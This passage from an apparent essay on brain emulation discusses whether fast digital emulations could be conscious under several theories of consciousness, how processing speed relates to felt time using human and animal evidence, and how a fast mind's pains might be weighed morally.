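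Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, raise a broader problem for the idea that the right computation produces experience. They simulated a simple computation in an artificial brain, recorded every neuron's response to a visual stimulus, and then replayed the recording into the same neurons. During the replay, the neurons would have fired the same way whatever the stimulus, so most of the computation was gone. Yet in one special case the replay left the ongoing activity exactly as it was. If experience is computation, it seems that either experience depends on alternatives that never happen, or a replay is as conscious as the original. Replays need no computing and could run as fast as the hardware allows, so if they were conscious, very fast experience would be easy to produce.

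Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that what a system would have done under other conditions matters, even if those conditions never arise. On their account, a system has the brain's organisation only if interfering with its internal states would have the same effects as interfering with the corresponding states of the brain. A table listing the right answer to every input would fail this test, and so would a replay of recorded activity. Their account, like the definition of a Turing machine, doesn't specify durations, so a faster copy would also satisfy it.

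A clocked simulation meets part of what Kanai and Ma require, because changing the stored voltage of one model neuron would change the later spikes of others. But they also require that the states be real distinctions within the machine, not labels chosen by a programmer, and they do not claim that present computers qualify. They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify the part of the organisation that is missing.

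### Integrated information theory

Tononi's integrated information theory, or IIT, leads to the same answer about speed but a very different one about devices. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist, starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and works out what a physical system would need in order to match them. His answer is cause–effect power over itself, meaning that the system's parts make a difference to one another. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) sets out how to measure it. In simplified form:

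1. For every state that the system's units could be in, find the probability of each possible next state. This requires setting the units to each state and seeing what follows, not just watching them.
2. Find the past state and the future state that the system's present state specifies most strongly.
3. Cut the system into parts wherever the cut does least damage, and measure how much of this cause–effect power disappears. The result, φs (phi), is the smaller of the losses for causes and effects.
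4. Repeat this for all overlapping systems. The one with the highest φs is a "complex", and only complexes have experiences.

According to IIT, experience exists at whichever scale gives the highest φs, so the units need not be the smallest parts. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) argued that a system can have more causal power at a coarse scale than at a fine one, in both space and time.

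*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two units. When both are on, each has a 95% chance of being on at the next update. Otherwise the chance is 5 or 6%. Each unit alone has a φs of 0, because its current state is almost no help in predicting its next one. The pair has a φs of 0.005 when treated as two units, but 0.788 when treated as a single unit that is either on or off, because that single unit very probably stays in its current state.

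A unit can also extend over time. In one illustration, Marshall and colleagues describe a large unit whose state depends on eight successive updates of its smallest parts. They count time in updates, not seconds. Speeding up every part of a system by the same factor doesn't change the probabilities per update, so φs and the number of updates in each unit stay the same.

A faster copy would have a shorter grain in seconds. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, found that integrated information in a computer model was greatest at the timescale of the mechanism that generated the activity. In recordings from fruit flies, the ratio of integrated information in waking flies to that in anaesthetised flies peaked at 5 milliseconds, though the raw values did not. If 5 milliseconds were the right grain for a fly, a copy running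 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) would have a grain of 5 microseconds.

This reasoning assumes that the copy is the same system running faster. A real device also has parts of its own, such as transistors or rods, and IIT requires checking those too. If a group of transistors had a higher φs than the network of model neurons they belonged to, the network would have no experience.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) carried out this check for a simple computer that simulates another system, in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the example in detail. The simulated system had four logic gates, and the computer used 117 to reproduce its behaviour exactly. The four gates formed a single complex, but the computer did not. Only fragments of the computer, such as the clock and the memory registers, had a φs above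 zero, and their causal structure would have been the same whatever the computer was simulating.

If this result holds for larger computers, a digital emulation would have no experience at k = 1,000 or any other speed. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch similarly suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many tiny complexes on the timescale of its clock. A gigahertz chip might then contain complexes with a temporal grain of about a nanosecond, but they would have nothing to do with the emulated person's thoughts.

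*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) showed that grouping many clock ticks into one long update can raise integrated information in simple systems. But Marshall and colleagues' newer rules limit how such grouping could apply to the emulation, because two large units may not share any of their smallest parts or act through the same intermediate parts. In the record run of the cortical model, about 13 neurons shared the arithmetic circuits on each core, and under these rules the circuits could not belong to all 13 at once.

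The difference between a neuron circuit and a rod-logic processor therefore comes more from their organisation than from their materials, silicon and diamond. In a neuron circuit, each model neuron has its own capacitor. A rod-logic processor running the same model would store the voltages in registers and reuse the same array of rods for one neuron after another. The processor would probably break up in the same way as the 117-gate computer.

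Supporters of IIT accept that silicon could be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *The Problem with Phi* reports that Tononi and Koch make the same claim for brain-like neuromorphic devices. The Heidelberg circuits might not qualify fully, because they send spikes between neurons as digital messages over shared lines. A mechanical computer with separate rods for every neuron and synapse might qualify. The hypothetical emulation at k = 1,000,000, with one processor per synapse, would at least avoid sharing processors, but nobody has calculated its φs.

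Noise might matter too. Marshall and colleagues use examples with some randomness, so that the system always has several possible next states. Neural circuits are noisy, but engineers design digital gates to be as predictable as possible. If experience requires some randomness, that predictability would count against experience in both electronic and mechanical logic.

The best-known criticism of IIT is the unfolding argument. Over a limited period, a long enough chain without feedback can give the same outputs as a network with feedback. Under IIT, the network has some integrated information and the chain has none, yet both would give the same reports of their experiences. An experiment that relies on reports therefore could not show that IIT is right. Hoel, who had earlier helped develop the theory's treatment of scale, argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025)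 that theories based on causal structure fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial, and that the same is true of many theories based on function. Supporters of IIT answer that a theory should start from experience itself, not from what people report.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses a thought experiment about gradual neuron replacement to argue against IIT. If the neurons were replaced by a simulation on an ordinary computer, IIT implies that the person's experience would fade while they still believed nothing had changed, which Chalmers found very hard to believe. The argument does not refute IIT, but it shows that a supporter must accept that people could be badly wrong about their own experience.

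IIT is also very hard to apply. A system of 117 two-state gates has about 1.7 × 10^35 possible states, and a modern chip has billions of transistors. Researchers therefore judge real devices by extrapolating from tiny examples and from general features of the devices' wiring.

### Electromagnetic field theories

When neurons fire, they create weak electric and magnetic fields, which combine across the brain. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden proposes that consciousness is the information in this combined field. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) argues that a network of neurons or logic gates brings information together only over time, as one part passes its result to the next, while a field brings it together in space. His theory also requires the field to influence behaviour, which he says it does by slightly shifting the timing of sensitive neurons' firing.

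A mechanical computer would have no such field. Its rods are electrically neutral and carry no currents. The force between two knobs is electromagnetic, since it comes from the repulsion between their electrons, but it fades within a fraction of a nanometre. The forces in different gates would not combine into a pattern that extended across the machine and affected its logic. On this theory, a rod-logic computer would feel nothing, however well it imitated a brain.

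Electronic chips produce electromagnetic fields, but designers separate and shield the wires to keep signals from disturbing one another. The fields therefore have almost no influence on the computation in digital chips or in the artificial neuron circuits built so far. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) proposes field-based computing as a route to conscious machines. An analogue circuit might come closer to what his theory requires if its neurons could sense and respond to their combined field.

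Speed alone would not be an obstacle. At k = 1,000, a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second would become 40,000 cycles a second. An electromagnetic wave of that frequency is 7.5 kilometres long in empty space, so the field would rise and fall at almost the same time throughout a machine the size of a brain. Even at k = 1,000,000, the wavelength would be 7.5 metres, still much longer than the machine.

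The theory's weakness is that fields combine information so easily. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, McFadden mentions that a Wi-Fi field carries a whole film to any point within range of the router. He can exclude the router by requiring the field to act on a system like the brain. But if the field matters because it influences neurons, wires that spread the same influence might do as well. He needs an independent reason to think they would not, which evidence that fields affect when neurons fire does not provide.

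A related proposal gives less importance to the field itself. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru think consciousness may need a hybrid kind of computation, which combines separate spikes with continuous processes and cannot be described without those processes. They allow that other materials could do this. Neuron circuits combine continuous voltages with spikes, so they have at least some of what the proposal requires, whereas digital chips and rod logic do not. The proposal is still vague about which continuous processes are essential, and a circuit designed to follow a simplified equation may omit them.

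### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think that consciousness consists of quantum events inside neurons. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states. Penrose argues that if the states put mass in different places, they also curve space and time differently, and the superposition can last only briefly before it collapses into one state. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), each such collapse in the brain is a moment of experience. The collapses occur in microtubules, tiny tubes made of the protein tubulin.

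Orch OR is the one theory here with a formula for duration:

τ = ħ ÷ E

Here τ is how long the superposition lasts, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, which grows as more mass is displaced. Hameroff and Penrose originally chose 25 milliseconds for τ, to match brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second:

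E = 1.05 × 10^-34 ÷ 0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10^-33 joules

Events 1,000 times shorter would last 25 microseconds and need 1,000 times the self-energy, 4.2 × 10^-30 joules. The difficulty is assembling enough mass in a single quantum state, since the energy itself is only about a billionth of the Landauer limit. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from 2026, reports that events of 25 milliseconds would need about 2 × 10^10 tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. If each tubulin contributes equally, events of 25 microseconds would need 2 × 10^13, the number in a few million neurons. The brain has about 10^19 tubulins, and using all of them would shorten the events to 50 picoseconds.

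Faster events would not necessarily speed up the stream of thought, because the neurons would still signal at their ordinary speed. An emulation on any of the three machines would have no microtubules. Penrose also holds that the events go beyond anything a computer can calculate, so simulating them would not produce consciousness. *Conscious active inference II*, a recent defence of the theory, accepts that similar events happen in non-living matter but calls them only "proto-conscious", because nothing in that matter organises them into complex experiences. On this theory, a machine would need a specially designed quantum part, with events that matched the speed of its processing, to be conscious at high speed.

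Most physicists doubt that microtubules could stay in a superposition long enough, because the warm, wet surroundings of a cell would disturb them. For shorter events, the superposition would not have to last as long, but it would involve more tubulins, and large superpositions usually break down sooner. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, another 2026 review, finds no empirical support for long-lived quantum states in microtubules at body temperature. An experiment has ruled out a related model by the physicist Lajos Diósi, in which collapse gives off radiation. According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, however, Penrose's version predicts no such radiation and remains possible.

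### Verdicts on three devices

The verdicts in the table assume each device runs the same detailed brain model at k = 1,000, with a simulated body and world running at the same speed. "Yes" means the device would meet the theory's requirement, not that the theory is correct. Some theories have more evidence than others. For example, experiments have linked ignition to reports of seeing, but nobody has shown that the quantum events in Orch OR occur in a living brain.

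| Theory | Clocked digital chip | Analogue neuron circuit | Mechanical computer (rod logic) | Effect of the higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Yes, if the model ignites | Yes, if the model ignites | Yes, if the model ignites | Ignition takes about 0.3 ms |
| Recurrent processing | Yes, if feedback in software counts | Yes | Yes, if feedback in software counts | Feedback returns 1,000 times sooner |
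| Integrated information | No, only unrelated fragments | Possibly, if the wiring matches the brain's | No for a processor that neurons share; unknown if each has its own parts | None, if every part speeds up equally |
| Electromagnetic field | No | No as built; possible if the field influences the neurons | No, it has no suitable field | No obstacle at this speed |
| Hybrid computation (Milinkovic and Aru) | No | Possibly | No | No stated limit |
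| Orch OR | No | No | No | Events 1,000 times shorter need 1,000 times the self-energy |

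## How processing speed relates to felt time: theories and evidence from animals and people

Suppose an emulation running at k = 1,000 is conscious. In one clock second it does as much thinking as the original brain would in about 17 minutes. Whether that second would also feel like 17 minutes depends on what makes time feel long or short, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that even for ordinary people.

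### Felt time and judged time

Suppose somebody spends ten minutes in a dentist's waiting room. The objective duration is ten minutes by their watch. The subjective time is also ten minutes, because their brain has been running at its usual speed. If they guess they have waited 15 minutes, that is the judged duration. The felt duration is how long the wait feels while it lasts. This is much harder to put a number on, and people usually say only that time is dragging or flying.

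Judged and felt duration can vary independently. A 2020 report by Jason Schukraft for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works partly on animal welfare, describes an experiment in which people did the tedious task of circling numbers. Those who were bored said that time had passed slowly, but they estimated the task's length as accurately as the others did. Mogensen cites similar findings for sounds. For tones of up to half a minute, how quickly time seemed to pass was unrelated to how long people thought a tone had lasted. The two were related only over longer periods.

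Some reports of felt time may really be about judged time. Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, opens with someone enjoying a party when a friend says they have to go. People often say afterwards that such an evening flew by. The psychologist John Wearden and his colleagues, whom Mogensen cites, think that many of these people did not feel time passing quickly during the event, and only found out that it was later than they thought. Most experiments on time perception measure judged duration, so they are only indirect evidence about felt duration.

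Comparing different minds is harder still. A hummingbird's normal experience presumably seems neither fast nor slow to the hummingbird. Lee's draft paper *Subjective Duration* (2013) describes two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone sounds to Slowly the way a two-second tone sounds to Quickly, and neither is mistaken. Slowly probably has the faster brain, since the world seems slower to him. Mogensen proposes finding out what changes in a person's mind when time feels unusually slow, then checking whether hummingbirds or fast emulations normally have more of it than people do. The main theories of felt duration disagree about what changes.

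### The pace of thought

According to cognitivism, an event feels long when a person thinks an unusual amount during it. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use this idea to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, draws on interviews that Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti held with survivors of life-threatening danger. Of those who had believed they were about to die, 78% reported a change in the passage of time, nearly always a slowing, and 68% reported that their thoughts sped up. One was a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour. The few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes, and the student spent them going over driving lessons for anything that might help.

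Phillips wants to keep the natural idea that hearing a note takes as long as the note seems to last. A climber who falls for one second and says it seemed like ten poses a problem, because the experience would have to continue for nine seconds after the climber hit the ground. Phillips proposes that people never perceive durations in absolute terms. They perceive that one thing lasts longer than another, and their own thoughts are among the things they compare. On this view, the climber perceived a fall that took up as much thinking as ten ordinary seconds, and estimated its length in seconds only later, from memory. Arstila thinks people notice their own speed less directly, for example from how often they can shift their attention or start a new action.

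Phillips's account also implies that an emulation at k = 1,000 would not be mistaking a one-millisecond tone for a one-second one, because on that account experience presents only ratios between durations.

*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) tested whether fear speeds up vision. Volunteers fell freely for 31 metres into a net, which took about two and a half seconds. As they fell, they watched a hand-held display on which digits alternated slightly too fast for a relaxed person to read. Faster vision should have let them read the digits, but they did no better than usual. Yet they later estimated that their own fall had lasted 36% longer than other people's.

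Stetson and colleagues concluded that subjective time has separate components that need not speed up or slow down together. They suspected that memory made the experience seem longer, because people remember frightening events in unusual detail. Phillips objects that their argument assumes time can feel slower only if the senses pick up finer detail. He suggests that the volunteers' thoughts could have raced while their eyesight stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that fear did not sharpen vision, but it does not show whether memory or faster thinking made the experience seem longer, because nobody measured how fast the volunteers were thinking.

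Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four proposed explanations for why time seems to slow under extreme stress. The senses might record more, the brain might sample more of what they record, it might process those samples faster, or memory might store them more densely. Arstila and Phillips reject explanations based on the senses or memory and favour faster processing, possibly with denser sampling.

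Whatever the explanation, survivors' descriptions can't be literal measurements of processing speed. If the student's few seconds were three, the brain would have to run 100 times faster than usual to make them last five minutes, and fear cannot speed up nerve cell membranes that much. Laboratory effects are much smaller. Phillips describes an experiment in which people had to say when five seconds were up while the experimenters moved them towards or away from a precipice. Those approaching the edge said so after 3.37 seconds on average, 20% sooner than those moving away, who took 4.22 seconds.

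Emotion also seems to affect felt time in ways that a general speed-up in processing would not explain. *The mind's clock in sport* (2026) reviews a study of novice skydivers, whose jumps took about 35 minutes in all. Those who felt more fear remembered the jump as longer, while those who felt more excitement remembered it as shorter. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat* (2024), the body's automatic arousal predicted how much a simulated danger distorted people's sense of time passing. Arousal may speed up thought, but that would need separate evidence.

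Cognitivism has trouble comparing different kinds of mind because nobody knows how to count thoughts. Lee and the philosopher Simon Prosser both doubt that the amount of conscious thinking has a natural unit. This is a serious obstacle to comparing a person with a honeybee, but less of a problem for an emulation, which has the same thoughts its original would have had, only sooner.

### Counting the frames of experience

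*A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (Merino-Rajme, 2014) proposes that a long event feels longer the more separate units of experience, or quanta, it spans. The theory is unrelated to quantum physics. Each quantum presents a short stretch of events as happening now, and that stretch feels one unit long. The felt duration of a very short event depends on how much of its quantum it seems to take up. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer made a similar proposal in the 1860s.

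Merino-Rajme thinks people have a rough impression of how many quanta have gone by. Mogensen suggests the number could determine felt duration without people being aware of the number, since hardly anybody notices their experience arriving in pieces. They might still notice a change in the frame rate, because a higher rate would let them see details that usually blur together.

Some evidence suggests that vision works in frames. In films, a turning wheel can appear to go backwards because it makes slightly less than a full rotation between frames. People sometimes see the same illusion when they look directly at a spinning disc in steady light, with no camera to divide the motion into frames.

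Mogensen describes a more precise result that Michael Herzog and colleagues found in 2020. They showed people a stream of vertical lines in which one line had a small sideways offset and a later line had an offset the other way. If the two offsets came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out and people saw neither. The researchers then used three offsets.

| Offset | Time | What happened |
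|---|---|---|
| First | 0 ms | cancelled with the second |
| Second | 330 ms | cancelled with the first |
| Third | 490 ms | did not cancel |

The second and third offsets were only 160 milliseconds apart. If the brain continuously combined everything from the last 450 milliseconds, the two should have affected each other. The result makes more sense if the brain processes information in separate blocks of about 450 milliseconds and the third offset fell into a new block.

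This is evidence that the brain combines some visual information in blocks, but it doesn't show that experience itself comes in blocks, or that more blocks would feel like more time. A 450-millisecond block also can't be a still picture, because people can see flicker in a light that flashes 50 times a second, which is more than 20 flashes per block. The psychologist Peter White reviewed the evidence for separate frames of experience in 2018 and found it unpersuasive.

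Some researchers connect the frames with the alpha rhythm, an electrical wave in the brain that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. People with slower alpha rhythms are worse at telling apart two events in quick succession, perhaps because both events are more likely to fall within the same cycle. Giovanna Mioni and colleagues tested the connection in 2020 by passing a weak alternating current through participants' scalps to speed up or slow down the rhythm. The participants had learned the length of a target stimulus and had to say whether new stimuli matched it. According to Mogensen, speeding up the rhythm made them judge durations as longer, and slowing it had the opposite effect.

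Because the experimenters changed the rhythm themselves, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. But the task measured judged duration, and the current might have changed the speed of a timing mechanism in the brain without changing how long anything felt. The alpha rhythm also naturally ranges only from 8 to 12 cycles a second, a factor of 1.5.

The candidates for a frame also have very different lengths. A minute of experience would contain about 3,600 frames if a frame is one cycle of the fastest flicker a person can see, about 600 if it is one alpha wave, and about 130 if it is one of Herzog's blocks. The choice hardly matters for an emulation, in which all these processes speed up together, but it matters a great deal for comparing species, because an animal could have faster flicker vision than a person and the same alpha rhythm.

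Merino-Rajme (2022) later allowed, in *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, that felt time does not always follow a single count. She proposes that when someone is absorbed in something, such as music on a train, time seems to pass on a separate branch, and that when the person returns to the main timeline, less time seems to have passed there. If so, two journeys with the same number of quanta could feel different, and an emulation's frame rate alone would not be enough to work out how long its day feels.

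### What there is time to do

*Explaining away temporal flow* (Lee, 2017) describes Prosser's view that people experience events in terms of what they can do about them. On this view, an event will happen "soon" if they should be getting ready for it, and it happens "quickly" if they would struggle to make it out and respond. Prosser imagines a twin on Slow Earth, where everything happens more slowly, including the twin's brain processes. He argues that the twin's experiences would be just like his counterpart's on ordinary Earth, even though each lasts longer by the clock. A person on ordinary Earth whose brain alone ran faster would see the world in slow motion.

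To describe the difference, Prosser uses the "A-second", a subjective measure of time that can correspond to different numbers of physical seconds in different minds. Lee accepts that the twins would have matching experiences, but he thinks the account of what those experiences represent is nearly circular. The twins' experiences have the same content but are normally caused by different physical durations. The content would therefore have to be something like "whatever duration normally produces this inner state", but that inner state is the experience Prosser set out to explain.

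Lee also asks why the things people can do should give durations a scale. An event that allows time to duck differs in length from one that allows time to run away, but that alone doesn't make one feel three times as long as the other. A scale would come more naturally from comparing events with some brain process that runs at a steady rate. Prosser objects that it is very hard to say which process that would be.

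### How much information gets in

Another theory is that time feels longer when the brain takes in or processes more information. Much of the evidence comes from the oddball effect. An experimenter repeatedly shows somebody the same image, then shows a different one, perhaps larger or moving, for the same length of time. The different image seems to last longer. Peter Tse and colleagues proposed in 2004 that the odd image attracts attention, and the brain then processes more information about it. David Eagleman and Vani Pariyadath put more weight on the repeated images, suggesting that they seem short because the brain processes them with less and less effort.

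Busy scenes have a similar effect. *Time perception without clocks*, a blog post by one of the researchers, describes an experiment that collected over 4,000 ratings of how long videos lasted. People rated busy scenes, such as city streets, as longer than quiet ones of the same length, such as offices. But more mental work doesn't always make time seem longer. In an experiment by Hicks and colleagues, people spent 42 seconds sorting cards by suit, knowing they would have to estimate the time. On average, they guessed that 31 seconds had passed, while people whose version of the task required no choices guessed 53. Sorting by suit seems to have left people less attention for the time.

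Lee's main criticism is that information could affect people's sense of time without being the same as felt duration. A brain could use the flow of information as a clock, as a sandglass uses the flow of sand. But a creature with no such clock could take in a great deal of information and have no sense of duration. Another could keep time with a dedicated circuit unaffected by how much information came in. Lee lists four possible meanings of "information", including how improbable a scene is and how finely the senses divide up time, and thinks the criticism applies to all of them.

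He also gives everyday counterexamples. Hearing separates events much more finely than vision, yet time does not seem to pass more slowly in hearing than in vision. Closing one's eyes cuts off most of the incoming information without making time seem to speed up. And time could pass in a mind that had only thoughts, mental images and pains.

Another problem is that duration illusions are often local. Pariyadath and Eagleman found that when an unexpected sound seemed to last longer, a light flickering at the same time did not appear to flicker more slowly. It should have if all of experience had stretched. Raising an emulation's k would change everything at once, so these illusions are a poor guide to how that would feel.

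Lee himself thinks that a long experience has no built-in felt duration. He thinks the brain turns signals spread out over time into a representation that exists all at once. A person hears a short run of notes in one brief experience, which also presents the timing of the notes. A whole afternoon is a series of such experiences. The closest it comes to having a felt duration is how long it seems in retrospect, which can depend on when the person looks back. Lee admits that this is hard to accept, particularly for pain, because most people think a long pain differs from a short one whether or not anybody looks back on it.

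### The same fast mind in two worlds

We can apply all the accounts to the falling coffee mug. An emulation at k = 1,000 watches it fall for 0.45 seconds of clock time through a camera that takes 60 pictures a second. In a simulated world that also runs 1,000 times faster, a mug falls in 0.45 milliseconds of clock time.

| Account | Fall in the ordinary world | Fall in the equally fast simulated world |
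|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | accompanied by 7.5 minutes' worth of thoughts | accompanied by 0.45 seconds' worth of thoughts |
| Quantum theory, with Herzog's blocks as the frames | 1,000 frames | 1 frame |
| Prosser's action-based account | easy to follow and think about, but too fast for an ordinary robot arm | the same as for the original person |
| Information density, counting perception only | 27 pictures | as much visual information as the original would get in 0.45 seconds |
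| Lee's retrospective view | looking back, about 7.5 minutes | looking back, about half a second |

Every account implies that a fall in the simulated world would feel the way an ordinary fall feels to an ordinary person, and nothing would seem slow. In an example of Lee's that fits this case, Slowly watches a two-hour film, and Quickly watches an accelerated version that takes one hour. Their experiences could be exactly alike at matching points in the film, so neither person could tell from their experience at any moment how fast it was going.

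In the ordinary world, the information-density account differs from the others. The camera delivers no more pictures per clock second than a person's eyes could use, so if only perceptual information counts, the mug's fall should feel about as long to the emulation as to anyone else. That is very hard to believe, because the emulation has so much time to think before the mug lands. If the information in its thoughts also counts, the fall should feel long, but the account is then close to cognitivism and has the same problem with units.

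Prosser's account has mixed implications in this case. The emulation could track every wobble of the mug and plan how to catch it, so the fall should seem slow. But if its arm took a second to respond, it would have no more time to catch the mug than a person with both legs in plaster has to escape a falling tree. Prosser thinks that the brain's internal organisation determines experience, so he would presumably say that the fall seems slow and the arm seems even slower.

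The contrast would also depend on the emulation's past. A person who had just become an emulation would remember how fast mugs used to fall and find the world almost frozen. A mind that had always run at k = 1,000 might find the same slowness normal, just as people don't feel that time is slow when they look at a growing tree.

If a simulated second feels like a second to an emulation, and 1,000 of them fit into one clock second, then on the quantum theory, that clock second contains about 17 minutes of felt time, because the frames add up. Whether this holds is less clear on the other accounts. Phillips allows comparisons within a mind but no absolute felt durations, so there may be nothing to add up and compare with somebody else's total. On Lee's view, the 17 minutes is how long the period would seem to the emulation afterwards. Using any of these totals to judge how bad a fast mind's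 pain is would require a separate argument.

### Fast eyes

Animals differ widely in how quickly they see. To measure this, researchers make a light flicker faster and faster until it looks steady to the animal. The flicker rate at that point is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. Most of the following figures come from Mogensen.

| Animal | Flicker-fusion frequency | Compared with humans |
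|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 Hz | 0.25 |
| Human | about 60 Hz | 1 |
| Pied flycatcher, a small songbird | 146 Hz | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 Hz | 3.3–5.8 |

A lamp that flashes 100 times a second looks steady to a person, but a flycatcher would see it flicker. Assassin flies take 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response, and they finish a hunt in about a quarter of a second.

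Schukraft used evidence of this kind to compare what he calls the subjective experience of time across species. He identified 13 measures, covering the nervous system, reaction times and how finely the senses divide up time. From these he estimated that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He thought this rate probably varies by no more than a factor of 100 across the animal kingdom, with humans near the middle. He gave a probability of about 70% that the differences between species are large enough to matter morally. His ranking differs greatly from one based on neuron count, which would put a honeybee far below a cow.

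An estimate based on several measures is stronger than one based on flicker alone. If an animal's nerves, senses and reactions are all fast, its brain as a whole may well do more in a second. But k has no exact meaning for a honeybee, because a honeybee is not a sped-up copy of some slower animal. The evidence is about how quickly parts of its nervous system work. Inferring "subjective moments" from that assumes that experience comes in moments and that faster processing produces more of them.

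### Why flicker is a poor measure of felt time

Flicker fusion thresholds are good evidence about the timing of vision. If an animal responds differently to a flickering light and a steady one, it must separate the flashes somewhere between its eyes and its muscles. But several facts make it doubtful that the threshold also measures how long a second feels to the animal.

Lee's point about hearing is especially hard to square with the idea that felt time follows the finest timing a sense can detect. The auditory brainstem can detect differences of 10 microseconds, while one cycle of flicker at the human limit lasts about 17 milliseconds. If the idea were right, a second of listening would feel about 1,700 times as long as a second of looking.

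Schukraft quotes the psychologist Alex Holcombe, who points out that human vision has several time limits, set by its different parts, whereas a video camera has one frame rate. Herzog's blocks are about 27 times as long as a cycle of flicker at the human limit. Flicker fusion also depends on brightness. People can see faster flicker in brighter light, but brighter light doesn't make an evening feel longer.

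In the free-fall experiment, the volunteers' falls seemed long to them, but the temporal resolution of their vision did not measurably improve. Cognitivism can explain this result, but if it is correct, flicker fusion is very little evidence about felt time, because it measures the speed of vision, not thought. A flying insect, for example, may need fast vision because the scenery moves past it so quickly.

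Flicker is most likely to be relevant to felt time if the quantum theory is right, since faster frames would both improve timing and lengthen felt time. Even then, the frames that matter might be the longer blocks, so repeating Herzog's experiment with birds or honeybees would be a better test than measuring flicker. If a honeybee's blocks turned out to be 100 milliseconds long, that would be some evidence that it has more units of experience per second than a person, but not that its seconds feel longer.

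### Warm brains and very fast ones

Changing the temperature of a brain is the closest natural equivalent to changing k, because it alters the speed of many processes at once. In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked his wife, who had influenza, to count out what she thought was a minute. She counted faster when her temperature was higher. Three decades later, the psychologist Alan Baddeley found that divers chilled by cold water counted more slowly. Both results fit the idea that the brain has a clock that runs faster when warm.

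The effects are necessarily small, because a fever speeds up nerve processes only slightly. They are also effects on judged duration, which may differ from felt duration. Someone with a fever who counts out a minute too quickly may not have felt that the minute was long. Pain and unpleasant moods during illness also make time seem to drag, whatever the brain's temperature.

Fast emulations lie far outside the range of any of this evidence. Schukraft's highest estimate for songbirds and honeybees is ten times the human rate. An emulation at k = 1,000 would be 100 times faster than that, and one at k = 1,000,000 would be 100,000 times faster. Even a well-established tenfold difference would leave the rule connecting speed with felt time uncertain. A mind ten times as fast would feel ten times as much time if felt time were proportional to speed, but only about three times as much if it grew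 with the square root of speed, and both figures are within Schukraft's range. At k = 1,000,000, the proportional rule gives 11.6 days of felt time per clock second, and the square-root rule gives 17 minutes.

The uniform speed-up itself gives the better reason to expect proportionality. After one clock second in an equally fast simulated world, an emulation at k = 1,000,000 would remember 11.6 days and describe them in as much detail as its original would. Under the square-root rule, the emulation would be wrong about nearly all of that time, even though its memory and reasoning were working perfectly. Chalmers found this kind of error hard to believe when he argued against fading experience.

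## Whether a fast mind's pains and pleasures are measured by the clock

If a conscious emulation at k = 1,000 has a headache for one minute of clock time, it goes through as much headache as its original would in nearly 17 hours. How bad this is depends on whether a pain is worse for lasting longer by the clock or for involving more processing. In humans the two have always increased together, so people have never had to choose between them in ordinary moral thinking.

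### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky favour measuring pains and pleasures by processing rather than by the clock. Under their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, whenever an experience's duration matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They don't argue for the principle, but they raise two cases where it would make a difference.

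In one example, a court sentences an emulation to four years in prison. If the court means calendar years, an emulation running at a speedup of k = 1,000 will serve 4,000 subjective years. If it means subjective years, the emulation will be free in 35 hours.

In the other case, a fast AI and a human are both in pain, and someone has to decide whom to help first. If relief takes half an hour to arrive, the human suffers for half an hour, but an AI at k = 1,000 suffers for almost three weeks of subjective time. Other things being equal, the principle implies that the AI should get help first.

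The principle covers only the duration of experiences, but part of the harm of prison is missing what happens outside, such as a child growing up. If the emulation's family runs at ordinary speed, it will have missed only a day and a half of their lives, however much time it experienced in its cell. A fair court might therefore need to consider both experienced time and clock time.

Something similar applies to theories on which a life goes well when people get what they want. A person who wants a forest to survive doesn't obviously gain more from its survival by thinking faster. The case for measuring by subjective time is clearest for pains and pleasures, which seem to matter because of how they feel.

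### How much depends on the choice

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses "super-beneficiaries", minds that would be far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Speed is one way a digital mind could become one, along with cheap copying, a low cost of living and more intense pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Such a mind could live thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, and they consider subjective time the right measure of how much well-being it gains.

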